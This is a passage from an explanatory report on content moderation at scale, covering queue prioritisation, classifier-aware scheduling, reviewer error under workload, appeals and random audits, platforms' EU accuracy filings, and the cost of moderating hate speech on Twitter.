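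The urgent reports now behave as if the others didn't exist. If *H* urgent reports arrive each hour and capacity is *C*, their average latency is 1 / (*C* − *H*), or three minutes. Little's law gives the latency of the rest. The average backlog is still 119 if all reports take equally long to review, and urgent reports account for only five of it. The other 114 are ordinary reports, which arrive at 19 an hour, so they take an average of 114 / 19 = 6 hours. In general, with *A* arrivals an hour in total:

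latency of ordinary reports = *C* / [(*C* − *H*)(*C* − *A*)]

The overall average is still one hour, but most reports get a decision within minutes and the rest take hours. These times also depend heavily on how many reports count as urgent. If the team labels 115 of the 119 reports that arrive each hour as urgent, those take 12 minutes and the other four take a full day. Some of Curl's reporters seemed to label everything critical, so a rule based on reporters' own labels would soon have become useless.

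In an overloaded queue, ordinary reports may wait forever. If 132 reports arrive each hour and 100 are urgent, a team that can review 120 an hour and reads urgent reports first will get to only 20 of the 32 ordinary ones. The ordinary backlog grows by 12 an hour, while urgent reports are still handled in three minutes. If urgent reports rise to 120 an hour, the team can't read any ordinary ones.

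Gocmen and colleagues give an example in which this is also the wrong choice. In each period, a text post and a video arrive, and the team can review only one of them. A text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. A video does 3 units in its first period, then has an even chance of doing no more harm or doing 6 units in each of the next four. The video looks worse by both current and expected harm, so a team that ranks strictly by either measure reviews every new video and no text posts.

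Each unread text does 10 units of harm, so the strict rule results in 10 units of harm per period. Reviewers could instead wait one period and then review a video only if it turned out to be harmful. Every video would do 3 units of harm, but half would fade on their own, which would leave time to review half the texts. Total harm would be 3 + 5 = 8 units per period, a fifth less than under the strict rule.

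A team can also reserve some of its time for low-ranked reports, but this doesn't add capacity. If reviewers can handle 120 reports an hour and 120 urgent ones arrive in that time, reserving 12 reviews for low-ranked reports makes the urgent backlog grow by 12 an hour.

### When the classifier makes mistakes

A team has to rank reports before anyone has read them, so large services use a classifier, a program that predicts what kind of violation each report involves. The simplest approach treats these predictions as correct. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* develops a version of the third rule that accounts for the classifier's mistakes.

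The corrected rule needs a *confusion matrix*, a table that lists how often items of each true type receive each label. The team can combine this table with how common each type is to work out the mix of true types under a given label. The rule then uses the average harm from delay and the average review time for that mix.

For example, suppose toxic comments take four minutes to review and harmless ones take two. The damage done by another minute's delay grows in proportion to the time a comment has already waited, and grows ten times as fast for toxic comments. Suppose also that 60% of the comments labelled toxic are toxic, as are 10% of those labelled harmless.

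| Label | Average cost weight | Average review time | Weight ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 minutes | 2.0 |
| Harmless | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 minutes | 0.86 |

A comment's rank is the last column multiplied by its waiting time. A comment labelled harmless that has waited about 23 minutes ranks equally with one labelled toxic that has waited ten. If the team trusted the labels, used cost weights of 10 and 1, and kept the review times unchanged, the first comment would have to wait 69 minutes. Correcting for labelling errors moves comments labelled harmless forward because some of them are toxic.

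The paper proves that no rule using the same classifier can do better than the corrected rule when the queue is very close to full capacity. It also tests the corrected rule in a simulation with real online comments but invented delay penalties and review speeds. Both the corrected rule and the rule that trusted the labels had higher penalties than an ideal rule that knew every comment's true type, but the corrected rule's excess was about 30% smaller.

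Among classifiers with 80% to 85% accuracy, some less accurate ones produced better queues than more accurate ones, and the harm from delay varied by as much as 15% to 20%. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but labelling a dangerous comment as harmless causes a much longer delay than labelling a harmless one as dangerous.

The proof assumes that the team knows the classifier's confusion matrix and that the matrix stays the same, but it may change after a major news event. The paper also warns that past reviews can give a biased estimate of the matrix. If reviewers rarely open the reports that the classifier ranks lowest, they won't find out how many it ranked wrongly. They would need to read a random sample of those reports too.

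## How often reviewers are wrong, and whether load makes them worse

Some reports are wrong, some decisions on reports are wrong, and some violations never reach a reviewer because nobody reports them. A service needs a different record to measure each kind of error.

| Error | Record that measures it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong report | Share of reports that reviewers confirm | Treats the reviewers as correct |
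| Wrong decision | Careful second review of randomly chosen decisions | The second reviewers make mistakes too |
| Violation that nobody reported | Careful review of randomly chosen items still online | Needs very large samples |

The confirmed share at curl and the 0.4% of Amazon's reports that survived human review both measure wrong reports.

A wrong decision is hard to define when the rule is vague. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), people labelling tweets as hateful or not reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of what an audit counts as error is therefore disagreement between competent people. Because of this disagreement, the paper's estimate of moderation costs assumes three independent reviewers per tweet. With three reviewers per item, the ten-person team in the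 earlier examples would decide 40 items an hour instead of 120.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best evidence that time pressure changes reviewers' decisions comes from the US patent office. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) covers 1.4 million applications that reached a final decision by July 2012. The office sets the hours for each application by technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, an examiner at GS-7 gets 45.1 hours per application and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical group, so a newly promoted examiner gets much the same mix of applications but less time for each.

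As examination time fell by about half, patent grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because they require piecing together several earlier sources. Owners later renewed the resulting patents less often, which suggests the extra patents were weaker.

Examiners' grant rates jumped at promotions and eventually fell in the years between them, a pattern that doesn't fit the explanation that examiners become more lenient with age. By their ninth year at GS-14, examiners were granting about seven percentage points less often than when they reached the grade. The last two promotions also reduce supervision, which could raise grant rates, but the rates rose at earlier promotions too, where supervision stayed the same.

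Frakes and Wasserman inferred the errors by assuming that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. Nobody re-examined the extra patents to see which were invalid. The direction of the change also depends on patent law. An examiner who can't set out reasons for a rejection must grant the patent, so approval is the quickest way to finish a case. Where rejection is quicker, a rushed reviewer may wrongly reject instead.

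### Rare violations are easier to miss

Automated reports can make reviewers more likely to overlook violations, even if each report gets as much time as before. Suppose half of a queue's 1,000 daily reports concern real violations, and programs then add 9,000 groundless ones. Only 5% of the reports now concern real violations, and people searching for something rare tend to overlook it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

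*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably, so they seem to have demanded more evidence before answering "present". Professionals such as radiologists showed no reliable difference from novices. Shorter time limits made no reliable difference either, so these experiments are evidence about rarity rather than haste. The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias.

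A hospital experiment found the same pattern in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where cancer was no longer rare, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in routine work. The radiologists knew the second session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, though one would expect them to try harder when they believed the patients were real.

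Evans and colleagues point out that planted cases could also serve as a regular audit. A moderation team could plant posts whose correct outcome it already knows and measure how often reviewers miss violations, without searching thousands of ordinary posts for them.

Moderation differs from visual search because a moderator often has to classify a whole post rather than find an object hidden in it. In some classification experiments without feedback, people widened the category as examples became scarce, the opposite of the effect in visual search. A moderator who rarely sees a threat might start to count milder remarks as threats. With feedback after each answer, people became too reluctant to use the category, as they do in visual search. More groundless reports could therefore lead to more missed violations or more wrongful removals, and the laboratory evidence can't settle which.

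### What is known about moderators

The nearest direct evidence comes from researchers who interviewed commercial moderators in India and watched them work through screen-sharing. These moderators typically had to assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That is one every 19 seconds without a break. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) reports that employers also expected at least 95% accuracy. A moderator who met that target could still make 75 wrong decisions per shift.

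One moderator could remove a post in two steps but needed four to reduce its visibility. To save time, she skipped items marked for reduced visibility, so impersonations, for example, often stayed up until a colleague dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators were more likely to remove such posts. Another moderator deleted every word her software highlighted, regardless of context, because her supervisor had told her to leave none on the profile. Like the patent examiners, these moderators chose the quicker action, but for them that meant removing or skipping an item instead of approving it.

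The study did not measure an error rate, and Chatterjee and colleagues note how little data exists on whether working conditions affect moderation decisions. Related research does not fill this gap. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) lists accuracy among six goals for volunteer moderators' tools but develops measures only for efficiency, workload and well-being. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested professionals, but on whether repetition makes false claims seem true. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* simulated the job realistically but left out its strict time limits, and only 6% of participants had ever moderated.

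No published study appears to have randomly assigned moderators different workloads and compared their error rates. Comparing quick decisions with slow ones is a poor substitute because hard items take longer, so slow decisions could be wrong more often even if extra time helps. A platform could run the experiment by randomly assigning quotas and having auditors who don't know each moderator's quota recheck a sample of decisions.

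Without such checks, managers could overlook a decline. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors can grow with volume. Suppose an organisation reviews 10,000 AI outputs, 5% contain an error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They find 400 and miss 100. If the volume doubles and rushed reviewers catch only 40%, they miss 600 but still find 400, so a chart of detected errors would show no change.

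### Why appeals do not give an error rate

Suppose a platform makes 100,000 decisions, users appeal 2,000, and the platform overturns 600. The overturn rate is 30%, but the known errors are only 0.6% of all decisions. Even if the platform judged every appeal correctly, the true error rate could be anything from 0.6%, if all 98,000 unappealed decisions were right, to 98.6%, if they were all wrong.

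People don't choose at random which decisions to appeal. Someone who knowingly broke a rule may not bother, and someone who did nothing wrong may not know how to appeal. The overturn rate can also change when the quality of decisions doesn't. If a platform adds a one-click appeal button and receives 8,000 more appeals, none of which succeed, the rate falls from 30% (600 of 2,000) to 6% (600 of 10,000). Nor does a reversal always mean that the first reviewer made an error. If a poster proves on appeal that he had bought a licence for a photograph, the first reviewer may have decided correctly on the evidence available.

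Disputes that reach an outside body have passed through several more filters. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that settle disputes under the DSA, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Just over half were eligible. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases: 52% for content that platforms had removed and 63% for content they had left up.

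A case counted toward that 59% only if a user objected to a decision, knew about the centre and filed an eligible dispute, and the platform then supplied the content. Platforms didn't supply it in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. The overall rate also depends on the mix of cases. The two separate rates imply that a little under two-thirds of the reviewed cases concerned content left up. At the same two rates, an equal mix would have lowered the overall rate to 57.5%.

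Disputes are also very rare compared with decisions. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied filed 630 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025 alone. All 24,000 disputes amount to about one for every 26,000 of those statements, which don't include decisions to leave reported posts up.

The centre's results are better evidence about disputed cases than about moderation as a whole. It disagreed with platforms in 70% of cases where they had left up posts reported as hate speech. That is a good reason to audit those decisions, though competent reviewers often disagree about hate speech.

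### What a random audit can measure

A random audit doesn't depend on who complains. Suppose auditors carefully re-examine 400 of the 100,000 decisions and find 20 errors, or 5%. If *p* is the share of errors found and *n* the number of decisions examined, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a 5% error rate in a sample of 400 decisions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 2.1 percentage points. The true error rate is therefore probably between about 3% and 7%. That is 3,000 to 7,000 wrong decisions out of 100,000, of which appeals uncovered only 600.

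The margin of error depends almost entirely on the sample size. An audit of 400 decisions is about as precise for a platform that makes 100 million decisions as for one that makes 100,000. If each careful review takes 15 minutes, the audit takes 100 hours. Halving the margin requires four times as many reviews. Auditing 400 decisions in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 2,400 hours.

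The formula fails when errors are very rare. If the auditors find none, it gives a margin of zero, as if 400 correct decisions proved that all 100,000 were correct. A better rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3 / *n*, or 0.75% in this case.

Auditors' own mistakes can distort the result too. If they catch every real error but also wrongly object to 2% of correct decisions, a true error rate of 3.1% will look like 5%. A larger sample would not correct this. Auditors may also apply a different standard from later reviewers. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which sent a random 5% to 10% of its draft decisions for quality review. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

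Measuring unreported violations requires a much larger audit. In the first section's example, software caught 60 of 100 violations among 10,000 posts, so about 0.4% of the posts left online broke a rule. On a larger service with the same proportions, a random sample of 400 remaining posts would contain fewer than two missed violations on average, and one in five such audits would find none. Estimating that 0.4% rate to within 0.1 percentage points requires a sample of about 15,000 posts. Even then, the software's recall could be anywhere from about 55% to 67%.

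### The accuracy figures that platforms file in the EU

Trujillo and colleagues collected the accuracy, precision and recall that eight platforms reported for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. The first three columns of numbers below show them.

The three figures can also be checked against each other. If a platform calculated them all on the same set of items, they determine what share of that set broke a rule:

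prevalence = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall / precision − 2 × recall)

The formula works because every error is either a missed violation or a false positive. Missed violations make up prevalence × (1 − recall) of all items, and false positives make up prevalence × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Their sum is 1 − accuracy. The results in the last column are approximate because the platforms rounded their figures.

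| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | around 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | around 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
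| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | around 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | around 59% |

YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for user content means its automated system caught about one violation in 670. At these rates, a million posts would include about 10,800 violations, and the system would catch 16 of them. Its accuracy would still be 98.9%, the same as if it had removed nothing. But YouTube probably doesn't leave nearly all violations online. It reported about 30 million actions it took on user content on its own initiative, and people may have made the final decision on many items that software found.

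It's not plausible that 96% of TikTok videos break the rules, so if TikTok used the same items for all three figures, it must have preselected them, perhaps by taking videos that its software had already flagged. Its recall of 94% would then leave out violations that the software never flagged. Facebook's 52% may come from a much broader set of posts, so the two numbers don't show that TikTok catches a larger share of violations.

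Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall figures can't all describe the same items. For a given precision and recall, accuracy is lowest when the set contains no harmless posts that the system correctly left alone, and it then equals 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1). With Snapchat's precision and recall, that minimum is 89.6%, but Snapchat reported 84%. Rounding is too small to explain the difference, which may come from averaging figures across countries.

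The breakdowns by language are also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. A platform could therefore make many more mistakes in Polish than in English without the published average showing it.

Outsiders also can't reliably use public records to separate human errors from machine errors, because the records don't make clear which decisions people made. X labelled nearly all its decisions in the EU's public database as non-automated, although it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but labelled none of their database entries as fully automated.

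Comparing a platform's transparency report with its database entries can expose contradictions like these, but the platform supplies both. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, therefore say such comparisons test coherence, not accuracy. They propose that regulators and approved researchers also check the entries against the platforms' original content and metadata.

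### Testing a target with existing records

Agarwal and colleagues, all at Meta, propose a way to use appeals without treating them as a random sample. They designed it for automated removals, but the arithmetic is the same for human decisions.

1. The platform chooses a narrow group of decisions, such as hate speech removals in one language during one month. Before seeing any results, it sets a precision target. A target of 97% gives an error budget *b* of 3%.
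2. It counts the removals in the group, *D*, and how many of those same removals it later reversed on appeal, *R*.
3. It chooses a cautious upper limit, *e*, for the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, for example because the platform restored a post as a goodwill gesture.
4. It calculates (1 − *e*) × *R* / *D*. If the result is larger than *b*, the platform missed its target.

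In the example, a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%, which is above the 3% error budget. The error rate exceeds the budget unless more than 36.2% of the reversed removals were not real errors (1 − 0.03 / 0.047 = 0.362). Readers can judge whether such a high share is plausible even if nobody has measured it.

Appeals give a minimum number of wrongful removals even if the people who appeal aren't typical, because errors that nobody appealed can only add to the total. For the same reason, the platform doesn't have to wait for every appeal. If all the reversals are real admissions of error, the target is already out of reach once 30,000 have arrived, about 64% of the eventual number.

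The minimum can be too low to be useful. In the earlier example, 600 reversals among 100,000 decisions are consistent with a 3% error budget, although the random audit suggested a true rate of around 5%. A result below the budget therefore doesn't show that the platform met its target. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, this check can never detect a breach of a 3% budget. Agarwal and colleagues would have the platform report such a result as "uninformative".

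Confirmed reports can set a maximum for recall in a similar way. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, and users' reports lead it to remove another 140,000 that it had first judged acceptable under the same rules. Even if all the original removals were correct, recall can't exceed 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%, so the platform can't have met a 95% target. The million must include every removal of violating content in the group, whichever team or program made it, or the calculated maximum will be too low.

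Comparing reversals with an audit instead of a target, and raising an alarm if they exceed the audit's upper limit on errors, doesn't measure quality. If that limit is sound, it will usually exceed the true number of errors, which is at least as large as the number of genuine reversals. Suppose the true error rate rises from 3% to 10%, and an audit correctly puts it between 8% and 12%. Reversals amounting to 4.7% of removals are still far below 12%, so the alarm doesn't go off. When it does go off, the most likely cause is a faulty audit or a mismatch between the records, such as reversals of decisions outside the group.

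The method is untested, since the paper contains no platform data. EU law doesn't require platforms to set a precision or recall target in advance, so outsiders usually have nothing to compare the reversals with. The law also doesn't define how to calculate accuracy. A platform could count every decision it didn't overturn on appeal as accurate, and then appeals couldn't be used to check the figure.

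A platform can also make the check less sensitive by granting fewer appeals. Overload could unintentionally have the same effect. If appeal reviewers have too little time and confirm most original decisions by default, reversals fall even as wrong decisions increase.

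## Machine ranking with human decisions

User reports cover only items that somebody noticed and complained about, so large platforms also use software to score every item by how likely it is to break a rule. Reviewers decide what to do with each item, starting with the highest scores and stopping when their time runs out. The software's ranking therefore determines which items they see.

### Why a poor classifier can still rank

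The fullest test of this design is *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, an audit of Twitter (now X) by Tonneau and colleagues. Native speakers labelled a large sample of tweets and judged an average of 0.29% to be hateful. When existing hate speech detectors scored the same tweets, about half of the hateful ones ranked in the top 3.2%.

In a million tweets with these proportions, 2,900 are hateful, and the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets contain about 1,450 of them. If software removed all 32,000, it would delete about 21 other tweets for every hateful one. But reviewers who read the same 32,000 would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample, so they would find nearly 16 times as many for the same amount of reading.

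A detector can rank items usefully if it scores violations higher than most other items, but to make decisions it needs a cutoff with most violations above it and little else. Tonneau and colleagues found no cutoff that combined high precision with high recall in any language. Many of the highest-scoring tweets were insulting or profane but didn't attack a protected group, so Twitter's hate speech policy allowed them. Others quoted hateful language without endorsing it. GPT-5.1, which gave a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, caught many hateful tweets but flagged far more harmless ones, though newer models may do better.

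### What stayed on Twitter

The researchers started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022 and drew 540,000 original tweets from eight languages and four countries where most users wrote in English. Three annotators labelled each tweet according to Twitter's own policy, and the lead author checked every tweet that any annotator had called hateful. The results imply about 225,000 hateful tweets a day across the eight languages, of which 11,000 threatened or called for violence.

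Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including those their authors had deleted. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind only 8.6% of the hateful tweets.

Ordinary tweets disappear too, so the researchers compared tweets with similar characteristics. Hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and widely shared hateful tweets no more likely than obscure ones. Twitter therefore doesn't seem to have prioritized the worst or most visible hate speech, although the sample contained too few hateful tweets to rule out small differences.

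Elon Musk bought Twitter about five weeks after people posted these tweets, and the new management cut moderation. But an earlier study found that only 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 were gone after a month, so removal rates were already low before the sale.

### How many moderators it would take

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a team that reads tweets in ranked order. They multiplied each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement, meaning its likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. The team reads from the top of this list, and its size determines how far it gets:

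share of tweets reviewed = (moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day) / (readers per tweet × tweets posted per day)

In the main version, each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, for eight hours a day. Three moderators read each tweet, so they settle about 267 tweets per moderator per day.

The researchers based staffing on the moderator numbers X reported for each language in 2023. They assumed that hate speech took up 31% of those moderators' work, the same as its share of manual decisions in 2024. Staffing at that level would prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets across the six languages with staffing figures. English, French and German users would see meaningfully less hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users would see almost as much as before.

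A large reduction would take roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic. This is mostly because people posted about nine times as many tweets in Arabic, but also because the detector ranked Arabic tweets less well. Lower wages partly offset the difference. The simulation sets pay at $20 an hour for English and adjusts it for local purchasing power in other languages, which gives $15.15 for German and $4.53 for Arabic. Ten times as many moderators would therefore cost about three times as much.

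Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful English tweets would cost $66 million a year, or about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 global revenue. The table shows what the same reduction would require across all eight languages combined, and how much that depends on the review process.

| Readers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0% |
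| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% |

These costs cover wages but not managers, training or software. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, whether or not anyone saw them, would cost 16.6% of revenue in the main version. Preventing exposure is cheaper because two-thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, and 11% received 80% of the engagement.

The researchers chose three readers per tweet as a cautious assumption, but the simulation generously assumes that moderators always reach the right decision and act before a tweet spreads any further. It also uses engagement from the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure the exposure that moderators prevent. A real team can't prevent engagement that has already happened, so the result holds only if the tweets with the most engagement in the first ten minutes also get most of the later views.

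The formula also assumes a utilisation of 1. Keeping moderators 90% busy, to avoid very long waits, would raise the 21,665 to about 24,000.

### If the volume doubles

The number of tweets posted is the denominator of the formula. If it doubles while the staff and the mix of content stay the same, the share that moderators review halves, just as it would if half the moderators left.

Suppose people post three million tweets a day in one language, and 360 moderators can review 96,000 of them, or 3.2%. If they review only the tweets with the highest hate scores, they find half of the 8,700 hateful tweets and miss 4,350. If volume doubles, there are 17,400 hateful tweets and the same moderators can review only the top 1.6%. Hateful tweets are usually more common near the top of the ranking, so the top 1.6% should contain at least half of those in the top 3.2%. The moderators would then find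 between 25% and 50% of the hateful tweets and miss between 8,700 and 13,050, two to three times as many as before.

To find the same share as before, the platform needs twice as many moderators. If volume grew tenfold and revenue stayed the same, the cost of moderation in English would rise from 1.3% of revenue to 13%. Tonneau and colleagues consider moderation affordable partly because it costs much less than the largest fine under the UK's Online Safety Act, which is 10% of global turnover, but at ten times the volume it would cost more than that fine.

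The tweets date from about two months before ChatGPT was released, so they can't show whether mass-generated posts would have the same mix. If the mix changes, the results could be much worse than the doubling example suggests.

A generator could write hateful posts that resemble harmless ones. If the ranking model scored these posts no higher than ordinary tweets, the 360 moderators would see only 3.2% of them. Hiring more moderators would hardly help, because they would have to read half of all tweets to find half of these posts.

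Someone could also generate harmless posts that look hateful. In the original example, 96,000 insulting but permitted tweets with very high scores would take up the moderators' whole day. Total volume would rise by only 3.2%, but the moderators would find no hate speech.

Generated posts could also spread exposure across many more posts. In the simulation, moderators can prevent most exposure with relatively little review because a few tweets receive most of the attention. If the same audience instead saw thousands of variations with a handful of views each, the amount of review needed would move closer to what it takes to find every hateful tweet. Variations with no early engagement would never reach a moderator, because the ranking formula gives them a score of zero.

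If new slang or a new style of generated text raises most scores, a team that reviews everything above a fixed cutoff will have too much to read. A team that reads the 96,000 highest-scoring items keeps the same workload, but the items most worth reviewing may no longer be at the top of the list.

### When to ask a human

Fixed cutoffs work badly even without generated content, because the number of posts and the number of available reviewers change from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule that takes the queue into account. It cites 2023 Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or more than 130,000 posts a day for each reviewer.

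In the model, the software makes three connected decisions. It *classifies* each new post, leaving it up or taking it down for the time being. It then decides whether to *admit* the post to the queue for human review. When a reviewer becomes free, it *schedules* a post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how quickly people can review that type.

In the Twitter simulation, a tweet stays up unless a person removes it, so the highest-scoring tweets are the most useful to check. Here the software can also take posts down, so a person adds little when the software rates a post as almost certainly harmful. The benefit of a review depends on how much harm is likely to result from acting on the software's best guess.

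Suppose a wrong decision about any post does one unit of damage per minute. If a text post is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, the expected damage is 0.5 units per minute whatever the software decides. If a video is 95% likely to be harmful and the software removes it, the expected damage is only 0.05 units per minute. Reviewing the text post therefore prevents ten times as much expected damage per minute, even though the video is much more likely to be harmful.

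The software admits a post to the queue if:

*β* × *L* × *T* ≥ *Q*

Here *L* is the expected loss per minute without a review, *T* is how many minutes people will keep viewing the post, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The scaling factor *β* is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the number of types and the longest viewing time. With two types of post and a viewing time of 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days) for both, *β* is 0.01. The left side is then 25 for the text post and 2.5 for the video, so the software sends a text post to reviewers if no more than 25 are already waiting, and a video if no more than two are.

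The threshold for asking a human to review a post rises as the queue fills. Each added post delays others, so when many are waiting, reviewing a new one must bring a larger benefit to justify the delay. Reviewers would have nothing to do if the software never asked, but if it always asked and posts arrived twice as fast as people could review them, reviewers would eventually see only posts that everyone had stopped viewing.

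Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation where staffing regularly dropped from nine reviewers to two. The rule's losses stayed close to those of an idealised benchmark, while five methods that ignored queue length did much worse.

The software also learns from reviewers' decisions, so it can't improve on posts that it never sends them. In another simulation, a simpler version of the rule always sent reviewers to the longer queue of text posts. Nobody reviewed any of the about 38,000 videos that arrived, 95% of which were harmful. The software left them all up because it had no evidence against them. Lykouris and Weng solve this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a type of post that the software has too little data on.

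Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to answers from language models. In their main experiments, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, an expert's review 0.25, and each waiting question 0.03 per round. The expert finishes about one question every three rounds. With these penalties, the system should never send the expert an answer that is more than 69% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. This threshold falls as the queue grows, and once eight questions are waiting, the system can't send any more.

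Applying such a threshold requires an estimate of how reliable each answer is. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and checking how many agreed. On a set of medical questions, the larger of their two main models was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. A method that used the level of agreement without adjustment had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best method that learned from the expert's corrections. Both models were small, so these results are weak evidence about how reliable the strongest systems' confidence is.

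Both papers also assume that the human is always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) instead lets human accuracy change with how much work a person has already done. Its method outperformed earlier ones that assume constant accuracy. It relies on fatigue curves based on psychology, so moderation teams would still need to measure how quickly their own reviewers tire.

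### Is the limit staff or ambiguity?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. Others argue that many cases have no clear answer, so extra reviewers would mostly add disagreement.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) supports the second view. In HateXplain, a public collection of labelled posts, 42.6% of the disagreement between annotators was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Models were at least 22 percentage points less accurate on posts the annotators disagreed about than on posts they agreed on, and three training methods failed to close the gap. Part of the gap is unavoidable because the "correct" label for a disputed post is only the majority's opinion.

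Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, argue that some disagreements are conflicts of values that better models can't remove. They gave one model five perspectives, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. If the model gave similar reasons from each perspective but reached different conclusions, they treated the case as a candidate for human review. On 1,000 posts, their measure of this pattern correlated at 0.41 with disagreement among human annotators, which is useful but far from reliable. A simpler measure of how much the reasons differed did almost as well, at 0.38.

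Records of real moderation show that moderators sometimes overrule one another. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that about one case in seven was disputed. Just over half of the disputes, or about 7% of all cases, involved only human moderators. The rest involved at least one bot, and when a person overruled a bot, they were usually restoring something the bot had removed.

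Moderators may disagree more often than that, since a second person rarely checks an undisputed decision. Alipour and colleagues also found that language models did worse on the disputed cases. Most of the communities were political, and the data end in November 2022, before generated posts were common.

The Twitter audit can be used to test the ambiguity argument. If unclear cases explained the low removal rate, Twitter should have removed more of the tweets that all three annotators called hateful. Of those, 20.4% disappeared, compared with 21.3% of the tweets that only one annotator had flagged. There were only 103 unanimous cases, so the first figure has a margin of error of about eight points, but the comparison gives no sign that Twitter acted on the clear cases and left the difficult ones.

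The other test compares languages by *average precision*, which measures how close the hateful tweets are to the top of the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the prevalence of hateful tweets.

| Language | Annotator agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Average precision of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| German | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| French | 0.51 | 0.31 |
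| Indonesian | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| English | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.28 |

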